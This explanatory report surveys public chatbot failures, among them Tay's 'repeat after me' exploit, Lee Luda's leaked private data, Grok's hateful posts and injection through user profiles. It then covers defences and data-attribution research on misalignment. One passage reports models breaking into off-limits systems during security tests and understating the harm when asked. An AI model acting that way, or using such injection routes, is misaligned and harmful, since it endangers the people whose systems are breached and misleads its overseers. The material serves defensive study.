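A bot that replies in public is harder to protect than a private assistant. Anyone can send it text, including groups who plan an attack together, and a screenshot of a single bad reply can reach millions of people. Removing the bot's tools and its access to private data limits the damage an injected instruction can do elsewhere, but it doesn't stop the bot from posting something harmful. Even if only 0.1% of its replies are offensive, a bot that posts 100,000 replies will publish 100 offensive ones under the company's name.

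### Tay

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter (now X) and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. The developers built it from filtered public data and lines written by a team that included improvisational comedians. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

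Microsoft had reasons to be confident in Tay. Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that about 40 million people in China were using an earlier Microsoft chatbot, XiaoIce. The company had also given Tay many filters, run studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested it. But XiaoIce's success was weak evidence that Tay would be safe on Twitter. XiaoIce mostly talked to people one at a time, on Chinese platforms that censor political speech, so few users had the chance or the motive to make it post abuse in public. XiaoIce also got into trouble by local standards in 2017, when the Chinese company Tencent removed it from the messaging service QQ after it reportedly told users that its dream was to go to America.

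Twitter users soon found that if they sent Tay "repeat after me" with a slur or a slogan, it would post the text. Many of the worst screenshots showed these posts. They are not evidence of learning, because a program with a fixed rule could produce them.

Tay also composed offensive posts that no user had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* also reports that Tay first parroted users and later generated racially and politically charged posts. Its output was inconsistent, insulting feminists in some replies and declaring "i love feminism now" in another.

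Microsoft first tried deleting Tay's worst posts, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, and took the bot offline after less than 16 hours. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 times, according to the encyclopedia article *Tay (chatbot)*. That is at least 6,000 posts an hour. A moderator who needs five seconds to read a post can check 720 an hour, so Microsoft would have needed at least nine moderators reading nonstop to keep up.

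Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and admitted a "critical oversight" in preparing for it. A spokesperson told eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". Statt notes in *Microsoft apologizes for 'offensive and hurtful tweets' from its AI bot* that Lee did not explain the vulnerability in detail. Most accounts assume that it was the repeat command and that users of the forum 4chan organised the attack, but Microsoft has never published the mechanism.

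It is uncertain how much Tay learned from its attackers, although people usually cite it as the standard example of a bot that did. It may have stored hostile phrases and reused them in replies to other people, as the promise on its website suggests. But a leading question can also draw a hateful answer from a bot that stores nothing, and some of the material may already have been in the public data used to build Tay. *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* argues that Tay turned abusive too quickly for learning from users to be the cause. This argument is weak because Tay posted 6,000 times an hour, so it had tens of thousands of messages to learn from within a few hours. Microsoft could settle the question with logs that record whether a phrase first arrived from one user and later went out to others, but it has not released any.

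A week later, on 30 March, Microsoft accidentally reactivated Tay during testing. Tay posted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then sent many users the same message telling them to rest. Microsoft took it offline again. Its successor, Zo, released in December 2016, avoided political subjects.

### Lee Luda

Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, also produced hate speech soon after its release, but most of the hostile material was probably in its data from the start. The startup Scatter Lab launched Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, presenting it as a 20-year-old student. The company also ran apps that analysed people's private chats on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service, to estimate how much a partner liked them. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports that Scatter Lab trained Luda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion of these messages from 600,000 users.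 The company then built a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, from which Luda chose its replies.

This design explains how rare hateful messages could surface so easily. If only one message in a million were hateful, the database would still hold 100 of them, and a question about a minority would lead the program towards those on that subject. A harmless message can also become a slur when the program reuses it. If somebody once wrote "creepy" about an insect, the program could pick that message as an answer about a group of people. Scatter Lab has not published the database, so nobody outside the company can tell how often each of these happened.

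Luda, also spelled Iruda, told one user that it "really hates" lesbians. Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* lists similar replies about Black people, disabled people and seats reserved for pregnant women. Luda also sent users what appeared to be real people's names, home addresses and bank account numbers. It sent all these replies in private chats, and they became public through screenshots.

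On 30 December a post about sexualising Luda appeared on a forum used mainly by men, and guides to getting sexual replies from the chatbot followed. Scatter Lab defended the service on 8 January and suspended it on 11 January, 19 days after launch. More than 750,000 people had used it by then.

Scatter Lab apologised for the discriminatory replies and said it had filtered hateful expressions whenever it found them during testing. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, accepted that filtering keywords could not prevent every inappropriate conversation, according to The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021). A list of banned words would not catch "creepy", because the word is offensive only as an answer to certain questions.

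Accounts conflict on whether users taught Luda to behave badly. An article from The Diplomat, copied in the AI Incident Database, describes groups of users "training" it to respond to sexual commands. According to a Korea Herald report in the same database, Kim denied a repeat of the Tay incident and said Luda would not immediately learn from its conversations. Oh agrees that Luda drew only on existing messages. The guides could have worked without any learning, because steering a conversation towards sex changes which stored replies fit best. But Oh doubts that couples' chats contain much hatred of gay people, which makes it harder to attribute all the slurs to the data.

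Scatter Lab said it had removed names, phone numbers and addresses, but South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that it had made no effort to delete or encrypt such details before using the messages to train Luda. The company had also posted 1,431 messages on GitHub, revealing 22 first names and 34 locations. The apps' terms mentioned "New Service Development", but the commission ruled that this did not amount to explicit consent for a chatbot. Oh notes that the other person in each conversation had not agreed to anything.

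In April 2021 the commission imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $93,000) for eight violations. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* breaks this down into a fine of 55.5 million won and a further penalty of 47.8 million. The total is about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users.

The court awarded much more per person than the commission's penalties had amounted to. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for users who had sued. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court rejected the company's arguments that it had disguised people's identities well enough and that the training counted as scientific research. *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Wooyoung Lee, 2025) reports damages of 100,000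 to 400,000 won per affected user. Scatter Lab appealed. If all 600,000 people had been entitled to the lowest amount, the total would have been 60 billion won, about 580 times the commission's penalties.

Scatter Lab brought Luda back in October 2022. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* describes a new version that writes its own replies with a generative model. Scatter Lab also added abuse detection and penalties for abusive users. Luda no longer has to send a stranger's message word for word, though a generative model can still memorise private details in its training data.

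### BlenderBot 3 and GPT-4chan

Two bots from 2022 help separate influences that are mixed together in the story of Tay. In August, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot with 175 billion parameters, to adults in the United States. It could search the web, and users could rate its replies. Meta planned to use the conversations and ratings in later training, not to update the model while people talked to it. Meta's researchers expected hostile users and had studied ways to recognise and discount their feedback.

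Within days, reporters and other users got the bot to claim that Donald Trump was still president and to call an antisemitic conspiracy theory "not implausible". Meta had not yet trained the model on ratings from the public, so these answers most likely came from its training data, the pages it found or the way people asked. Meta kept the bot online and reported that users had flagged 0.11% of its replies as inappropriate. At Tay's volume, that rate would have meant about 106 flagged posts in 16 hours. Both figures probably undercount inappropriate posts, since many users never flag anything.

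GPT-4chan picked up its abusive language from its training data, not from users trying to manipulate it. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes machine learning videos, described fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. After training it, he let bots running the model post on the same board without telling its users. The bots posted about 15,000 messages in the first day and over 30,000 in all, many of them abusive. Some users became suspicious because so many posts carried the flag of the Seychelles.

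Kilcher described the project as a prank and said that the board was already full of such posts. Critics replied that this did not justify an experiment on people who had not agreed to it, and hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning the deployment. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, blocked downloads of this one. The bot's behaviour is unsurprising given its training data. It had learned to write like the board's users before it began posting there, so they could hardly have made it much worse.

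### Grok in May 2025

Grok's public account replies to people who mention it on X, and xAI can change its behaviour for everybody within minutes by editing the system prompt. On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball, software and other unrelated subjects, though users had done nothing to provoke this.

The posts continued for several hours. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not name the person responsible. Some critics suspected a link with Musk, who had often made similar claims about South Africa, but no evidence has emerged that he ordered it.

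xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Less than two months later, a worse failure tested all these measures.

### "MechaHitler"

Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that, over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated other code that supplies text to the model. It later said that this update had brought back a set of old instructions.

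On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" (a name from a video game) and suggested that people with certain Jewish surnames were behind hatred of white people. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* quotes a post where Grok approved of camps and called Hitler's methods "effective because it's total". Grok also wrote violent sexual fantasies about a real person at users' request.

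The old instructions were active for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI paused Grok's text replies that evening, and Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

On 12 July xAI apologised and published its explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduces. The company tested the instructions by removing them in various combinations and blamed three passages. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. The third was an instruction to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these made Grok follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

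This mechanism is plausible because a model already tends to continue the kind of text in its context, and these instructions strengthened that tendency. In a thread full of abuse, "reflect the tone" is close to an order to be abusive. The attackers didn't need to hide an instruction in their posts, as they would for a prompt injection, because the operator had already instructed the model to match the tone of the thread.

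The explanation cannot account for every post, though. The historian Angus Johnston called it easy to disprove, writing that in one of the most widely shared threads Grok had introduced the antisemitic theme without any earlier bigoted post and had persisted when several users objected. Grok had also posted about "Jewish executives" in Hollywood on 6 July, a day before the update that xAI blamed.

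Neither objection rules out the instructions as a cause. An instruction to be unafraid of giving offence can produce an offensive post in a polite thread, and so can the published line about politically incorrect claims, which was in force by 6 July. The objections do rule out the simpler explanation that Grok merely echoed extremists. xAI also stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That is true of the trigger, since the company did not retrain the model that night. But the instructions mentioned neither Jews nor Hitler, so the content had to come from the model's training, the posts it read or both. xAI published no results from its tests, so outsiders cannot judge how much each instruction contributed.

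xAI removed the politically incorrect line and the old code and published the new prompt. A Turkish court had by then blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting President Erdoğan, and Poland's government said it would report xAI to the European Commission. The commercial damage was limited. On 14 July the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI and three other AI companies.

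### Grok 4 and its own publicity

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, and some users who asked for its surname received the answer "MechaHitler". Grok 4 had no surname and no stored answer to the question, so it searched the web. The web was full of articles and jokes about the previous day's posts, and the model took the name from them. This was a feedback loop without any training. The bot's output became news, and the news became its input.

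Grok 4 also searched for Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) credits Simon Willison with the discovery and calls it more revealing than the antisemitic posts. Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt and thought it was probably unintended. xAI similarly explained that, when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none and then looked for what xAI or Musk had said. Even if unintended, this gave Musk's posts special weight in answers to all users.

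On 15 July xAI said it had fixed both problems. It changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

### A repeat of Tay's weakness in 2026

In August 2026 users found that Grok also read their X profiles before replying. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), drawing on a report by Futurism, describes how they put provocative statements there and got Grok to repeat them. Grok falsely accused Musk of viewing child sexual abuse material and called for his murder. When users asked for an explanation, Grok attributed the posts to prompt injection and called the accusation a system error with no evidence behind it.

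A model cannot inspect the software around it, so its explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. The match between the profiles and the posts is better evidence. Ten years after Tay, users could again make a large company's bot publish sentences they had written. Grok would do this without a repeat command if it treated a user's profile as information.

### The routes compared

| Bot | Where the hostile text came from | Who controlled that source | How long the failure lasted |
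|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Commands to repeat text, perhaps stored phrases | Users | Under 16 hours |
| Lee Luda, 2020–21 | Private messages used as replies | Scatter Lab | 19 days |
| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Probably training data, web searches and leading questions | Meta, website owners and users | Meta kept it online |
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Fine-tuning data from a hateful forum | Kilcher | About two days |
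| Grok, May 2025 | A changed system prompt | Somebody with access at xAI | Several hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions, with users' posts in the thread | xAI and users | 16 hours |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Search results about Grok | Website owners and X users | Up to six days |
| Grok, August 2026 | Text in user profiles | Users | Not reported |

Of the eight failures, only Tay's may have been caused by learning from users after launch, and nobody has established that it was. A rule against such learning would not have prevented the other seven. Developers controlled the text or the instructions in at least half of these cases, so blaming hostile users, as Microsoft did and as Musk did at first, leaves out much of what went wrong. The table covers only failures that became famous, so it can't show how common each route is among bots in general.

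### Whether to learn from users

A public bot should not update its weights or its stock of phrases while it is talking to people. The developer can save conversations, select some of them later, and test the retrained model before releasing it. Little is lost by waiting, since most of the benefit of user data doesn't depend on using it the same day.

Selection has to take account of who sent each message, because a few hostile users can supply much of the data. Suppose a bot has 1,000 users, of whom 20 are hostile, and each hostile user sends 50 times as many messages as an ordinary one. The 20 send 1,000 messages for every 980 from everyone else, so 2% of the users supply just over half of the data. If the developer takes the same number of messages from each user, the hostile share falls to 2%. Attackers can get around this limit by opening more accounts, so it works best with a check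 for new accounts that send near-identical text.

A hostile share of 2% may still be too much. Attackers can supply every example on a subject that ordinary users never mention, and the backdoor experiments suggest that a small number of documents can be enough when the clean data contains no competing examples. The developer should therefore check unusual subjects separately before training.

A bot's saved notes about one user should not affect its replies to another. The developer also needs permission from the people whose messages it uses, including the other person in a private chat. Scatter Lab's case shows that a vague clause in the terms of a different app may not be enough.

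### Whether to repeat text

Public bots should have no command that posts a user's words unchanged. Removing the command is not enough, because users can ask for the same thing in other ways, such as a translation, a summary of a slogan, a poem whose lines begin with certain letters, or a reply that addresses them by a display name they have just changed to a slur.

The safest general rule is to judge every post as if the bot had produced it unprompted. A screenshot usually cuts off the request, so readers cannot tell a repeated insult from an original one. A program can compare each draft with the user's message, display name and profile, and hold back the draft if it contains a long match that a classifier flags as abusive or that accuses a named person. The classifier should receive the question along with the reply, or it will miss cases like Luda's, in which an ordinary word becomes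 a slur only as an answer.

Blocking all repetition would be too strict, because a bot that corrects false claims has to restate them, and users may ask what an offensive foreign phrase means. The bot can often describe the phrase without printing it. Where exact wording matters, it can answer in a private message, which is less useful to anyone who wants a screenshot of a public post.

### What to read before replying

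Anyone who can write to a source that a bot reads can influence the bot's replies. The operator should list these sources and, for each one, check who can write to it and whether the bot needs it.

The bot usually needs to see the post that a user asks about. Earlier posts in the thread often help too, since a question such as "is this true?" makes no sense without them. But the bot should use these posts to work out what the question means, not how to behave. xAI made the mistake of instructing its bot to reflect the tone of a post, which gave users control over the bot's tone. An operator can prevent this by setting a fixed tone.

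User profiles are seldom worth showing to the bot, because they rarely help it answer a question and their owners can change them at any moment. If the bot needs a user's language or country, the software can extract that value and leave out the rest.

Searches need particular care when the question is about the bot, its maker or its owner. The operator can put short, fixed answers about the bot's name, version and developer in the system prompt and turn off searches for those subjects. A sentence saying that Grok has no surname might have prevented the second round of MechaHitler replies. For questions about current events, the operator can exclude the bot's own posts, and articles that quote them, from its searches. Otherwise, searches will keep returning a single day's bad posts for as long as people write about them.

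### How to stage prompt changes

A few words in a system prompt can change every reply, so a prompt change deserves the same care as a code change. Somebody other than the author should approve it, and the system should not load a prompt without that approval. A written policy is not enough because people can bypass it, as somebody did with xAI's review process in May 2025.

Reviewers also need to see all the instructions the model receives. According to xAI, the harmful instructions in July came from code outside the published prompt file, so anyone who read only that file would have missed them. The software should record the complete context that reaches the model, and a test should compare it with the approved version after every update. A published prompt helps outsiders only if it includes everything the operator sends to the model.

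Many companies release changes to a small share of traffic first, but this often misses rare failures. If a new prompt makes one reply in 1,000 extremist, a trial of 200 ordinary replies has about an 82% chance of showing none, and the operator would probably approve the change.

Replaying hostile threads is much more sensitive. If the same prompt fails in one hostile thread out of ten, the chance that at least one of 50 stored threads will reveal it is

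$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

assuming that the threads fail independently. A good collection would include abusive arguments, polite threads on sensitive subjects, requests to repeat text and questions about the bot's identity. The polite threads matter because some of Grok's posts in July apparently needed no provocation. The operator should generate several replies to each thread, compare them with those from the old prompt and add every new attack to the collection.

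The easiest precaution is to make changes on a weekday morning, so that the people who understand them have a full working day to notice a problem. The May change went live at about 3:15 a.m. and the July update at about 11 p.m. in California, where xAI has its main offices.

### Who can switch it off

Somebody must be on duty whenever the bot is posting, with the authority to stop it without asking a manager. xAI promised a monitoring team in May, but the July instructions stayed active for 16 hours. xAI said in its statement that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once. If that is right, Grok kept posting with the July instructions for at least three more hours. The person on duty should pause the bot before investigating, because a paused bot does almost no harm.

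A company should write a rule before launch for when to suspend the bot, such as after any confirmed post that praises genocide or reveals a private address, rather than judge how serious the first few posts look. Scatter Lab received complaints about sexual abuse and hate speech for nearly two weeks, but suspended Luda only after the controversy had spread to privacy. With a rule already in place, the company doesn't have to argue about whether to suspend the bot during a crisis.

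Software can apply a similar rule faster. Suppose a classifier normally flags one reply in 1,000, and the software pauses the bot when it flags ten among the last 1,000. If flags occur independently, chance alone would cause a false alarm in about one in nine million batches of 1,000 replies. At Tay's rate of 6,000 posts an hour, a serious failure would pause the bot within ten minutes. In practice flags come in bursts, for example after a terrorist attack, so false alarms will be more common. The operator can also limit how many replies the bot posts per hour, which gives people and software more time to react.

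The shutdown switch should be able to stop some functions separately, such as replies to new accounts or searches, so that staff don't hesitate to use it. It also has to cover every copy of the bot that can reach the public account. After Microsoft took Tay offline, a test brought it back, so test systems should not hold the password to a live account. Before restarting a bot, the operator should replay the posts that caused the shutdown and have a second person confirm that the repair works.

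## Tracing a harmful output to its cause

To choose the right fix, an investigator has to find out whether a harmful output came from the context, the weights or both. Some tests take minutes and others require retraining a model, so the quickest should come first.

### The order of investigation

The investigator needs a log of everything the model received, along with the model version and settings, and should change one thing at a time.

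| Step | What the result can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay the logged context many times | If the output recurs, a faked screenshot or a vital gap in the log | Whether the context or the weights are responsible |
| 2. Remove retrieved text and saved notes | If the rate stays the same, the removed item as the only cause | Whether another item has the same effect |
| 3. Restore the previous system prompt | If the rate stays the same, the latest prompt change as the only cause | Whether older instructions, present in both prompts, contribute |
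| 4. Give the same context to earlier model versions | If they do the same, the latest training as the origin | Which earlier stage is responsible |
| 5. Search the training data, then retrain without the suspects | If the rate stays the same, those examples as the only cause | Whether other examples teach the same thing |

A single replay is weak evidence because a model's replies to the same input vary, and even 200 replays can miss a rare output. The output may also fail to recur because the log is incomplete or the provider has changed the model.

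Removing items one at a time can also mislead. If a web page and a saved note contain the same false claim, removing only one may not change the output. The investigator should also add each item alone to an otherwise clean context.

Long agent sessions are harder to replay. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. Its researchers edited the logged sessions and reran the models from chosen points. Claude Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when a reminder of which systems were off limits was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A model tends to continue what it has already been doing, so a replay should start before the first sign of trouble.

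Asking the model to explain its output is easy but unreliable. Mythos 5's answers acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the question was described as a private note.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a travel company's assistant insults a customer after reading a page of hotel reviews. The investigator replays the logged context 200 times with the page and 200 times without it. A grader who doesn't know which replies are which counts 24 abusive replies with the page and 2 without. The rates are 12% and 1%, a difference of 11 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance, is

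$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{200} + \frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{200}} \approx 0.024$$

or about 2.4 points. The difference is more than four times that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The page probably raises the rate of abuse in this conversation by 6 to 16 points.

The result does not show that somebody hid an instruction in the page, because angry reviews or the extra length could have the same effect. To find the cause, the investigator can substitute a calm page of the same length, then restore the original and remove one paragraph at a time.

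The model gave two abusive replies without the page, so removing the page will not end the abuse completely. Two replies are too few to measure the remaining rate precisely, and it could be between about 0.1% and 3.6%.

The model may also be part of the cause. If an earlier version gives only 3 abusive replies in 200 with the same page, the newer version is easier to trigger, and a different page could trigger it later.

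### When a prompt and training both contribute

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless real case in which the prompt was only part of the cause. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, and a later version used the word even more. Responses written under the system prompt for an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

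Removing the prompt would therefore have cut the rate sharply, and an investigator might have stopped there, but OpenAI also examined outputs from reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. During training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but its fine-tuning data included goblins, and it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did.

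An investigator can test whether a new prompt and a new model together caused a harmful output by running the old and new prompts on both the old and new models. If only the new prompt on the new model produces the output, both changes contributed.

### How data attribution works

Comparing versions of the model may narrow the cause to one stage of training, but that stage can include a million examples. Data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to the output.

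Let $\theta$ be the trained weights, $\ell(\theta,z)$ the loss on a training example $z$, and $\phi(\theta)$ a measure of the harmful behaviour, such as the log probability of a set of harmful answers. A gradient, written $\nabla$, is the direction in which changing the weights raises a quantity fastest. Suppose the example counts slightly more in training, by an amount $\varepsilon$. The weights then shift by a small amount $d$, until the pull of the example balances the resistance of the rest of the data:

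$$Hd = -\varepsilon\nabla\ell(\theta,z)$$

Here $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Solving for $d$ and multiplying by the gradient of $\phi$ gives the change in behaviour. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence of the example:

$$I(z) = -\nabla\phi(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta,z)$$

The last term is the direction that would raise the loss on the example, and the minus sign reverses it because training lowers that loss. The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ shrinks the parameter change in directions that would sharply raise the loss on the other data. The first gradient converts the parameter change into a change in behaviour, so a positive influence means the example makes the harmful behaviour more likely.

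The exact calculation is impractical for a large model. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take about 100 million terabytes, and the matrix would still have to be inverted. A method called EK-FAC makes the calculation manageable by approximating the Hessian layer by layer, but it is still slow.

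Gradient similarity leaves the Hessian out. If $\phi$ is the log probability of the harmful answers, then $-\nabla\phi$ is the gradient of the loss on those answers. Calling it $g_h$ and the gradient for the training example $g_z$, the score is

$$s(z) = \frac{g_h \cdot g_z}{\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_z\rVert}$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means that a training step on the example would move the weights in almost the same direction as a step on the harmful answers. The score ignores how other training data would counteract that movement, so it can rank examples but cannot predict how much removing them would reduce the behaviour. Researchers also compress each gradient into a short list of numbers in a way that roughly preserves the angles between gradients.

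### Which bad examples matter most

Researchers can test a ranking by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining the model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used this test for emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then removed different fifths of the data and trained 12 models for each choice. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text.

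| 20% of examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Chosen at random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | Little change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Removing the most influential fifth of the examples helped only modestly, because the remaining examples still gave bad advice. Training on a selected 5% of the data, about 295 examples, produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced only 20%. A random 5% produced slightly more misalignment than the whole set, so a developer who deletes most of a bad dataset may gain nothing.

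The most influential examples were often absurd. In one, the advice to a landscaper who wanted to become an interior designer was to avoid courses and spend six months watching home renovation shows. In one of the least influential, the advice to a software engineer with 14 years of experience was to take a beginners' course. This fits the finding by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues that extreme errors cause more misalignment than mild ones. But ratings of wrongness and overconfidence explained only part of the ranking, and selecting data by those ratings had weaker effects.

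An example's influence also partly reflects how well it teaches the narrow task. Models trained only on the least influential fifth of the examples gave bad advice on the training subject slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full set.

The training examples that mattered most differed between models. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the scoring with different random seeds for one model, the rankings had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. The correlation between different models' rankings was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Filtering with another model's scores still helped, but usually less than filtering with the model's own. An investigator should therefore compute the scores on the affected model if possible.

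### Why the best classifier was not the best guide

In another test, Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. Given one random example of each, WildGuard would assign the bad one the higher harm score 99.98% of the time, while EK-FAC would assign it the higher influence score 91.71% of the time. Yet removing the top fifth of examples by influence score reduced misalignment slightly more than removing the top fifth by harm score.

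The reason is that half the data was bad and the researchers removed only a fifth. Even a perfect classifier would have to leave most of the bad examples in place, so the result depends on which bad examples are removed first rather than on how well the classifier tells good from bad. WildGuard ranks them by how harmful they look, while influence estimates how much each one changes this model.

When developers can remove enough examples to cover all the bad ones, recognising them matters more. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, then removed 6,000. A language model judge found 97.3% of the bad examples, and misalignment fell from 18.7% to zero. EK-FAC influence scores found 70.8%, and misalignment fell only to 12.2%, barely better than the 13.9% after random removal. If a dataset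 is plainly bad, a developer should identify and remove all of it. Influence scores are more useful when the harmful examples look ordinary or removing them all is impractical.

### Tracing faults in real post-training data

Ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's safety training even when no example looks harmful. *Follow the Gradient*, published in October 2026, traces this loss in Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset. It computes gradients for only the last four blocks of a small model, so it can process all 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors. It then compares these gradients with those of known unsafe answers and removes the examples whose gradients match most closely.

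Using scores from a Qwen model to remove 20% of the training data made three small models harder to attack. The success rate of an automated attack fell from 47.7% to 37.0% for Qwen, from 38.0% to 30.3% for Llama and from 48.3% to 41.3% for Olmo. Filtering the same amount with a language model as judge had little effect. Because the Qwen scores also helped Llama and Olmo, the model used for scoring does not always have to match the trained model exactly.

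Removing more data reversed the gain. The table shows the attack's success rate against the Llama model.

| Share of data removed | By gradient similarity | By language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 35.0% | 36.3% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 35.0% |
| 20% | 30.3% | 39.0% |
| 40% | 39.0% | 43.0% |

One possible reason is that the filter also removes useful safety training. At the 20% setting, it discarded about 40% of two subsets devoted to safety, including some plain refusals of harmful requests. Other removed examples often contained failed Python commands or simple arithmetic word problems. The researchers do not claim that these features cause the loss of safety.

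In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, made the search easier by comparing OLMo 2 7B before and after training on ranked pairs of answers. When a harmful request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, the earlier version usually refused, but the later one often obeyed. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the two versions' answers, then looked for training pairs with a similar difference between the preferred and rejected answers.

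In many of the pairs identified, the preferred answer obeyed a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%. Swapping the two labels on the top-ranked pairs reduced it by 78% but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Twenty models had written the answers, and removing the data from the worst four reduced the behaviour by 84%. Good records of where data came from can therefore be as useful as a score for every example.

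Rosser and Lee had much less success with everyday behaviours. They fine-tuned an OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and tried to remove behaviours such as presenting both sides of an argument or telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these, with the exception of refusing harmful requests, deleting the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible worked no better than deleting 10% at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet the model continued to use it.

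Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced most of these habits. The researchers suspect that the model had learned them before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant persona that almost any fine-tuning data can bring out. In that case, an investigator searching the fine-tuning data for the cause should look at earlier training instead. The experiments used a small sample of the original data and trained only added weights, so full training might give different results.

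Finding the data that caused a fault does not guarantee a repair. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a way to find problems in ranked answers before training on them. The method traced a model's invented web links to a cluster of examples on sensitive topics, but the available corrections only partly reduced the problem. They worked better on a deliberately planted fault, in which altered examples had made a model mention goblins in about half its responses. Goodfire sells tools for this work, so independent tests would be valuable.

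### Matching outputs to training text

A text search can be a useful first step before attribution. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer word for word with all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train an open model. It uses an index that sorts every position in the data by the text that follows. Finding a passage in such an index by repeatedly halving the search range takes about 42 steps. The tool finds the longest match from each point in the answer, keeps the matches made of the rarest words and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The process takes about 4.5 seconds.

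Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show the document caused the output. The model might have produced the same words without it. But a match proves that the words were in the training data, which is useful when investigating an unusual slogan or a suspected trigger.

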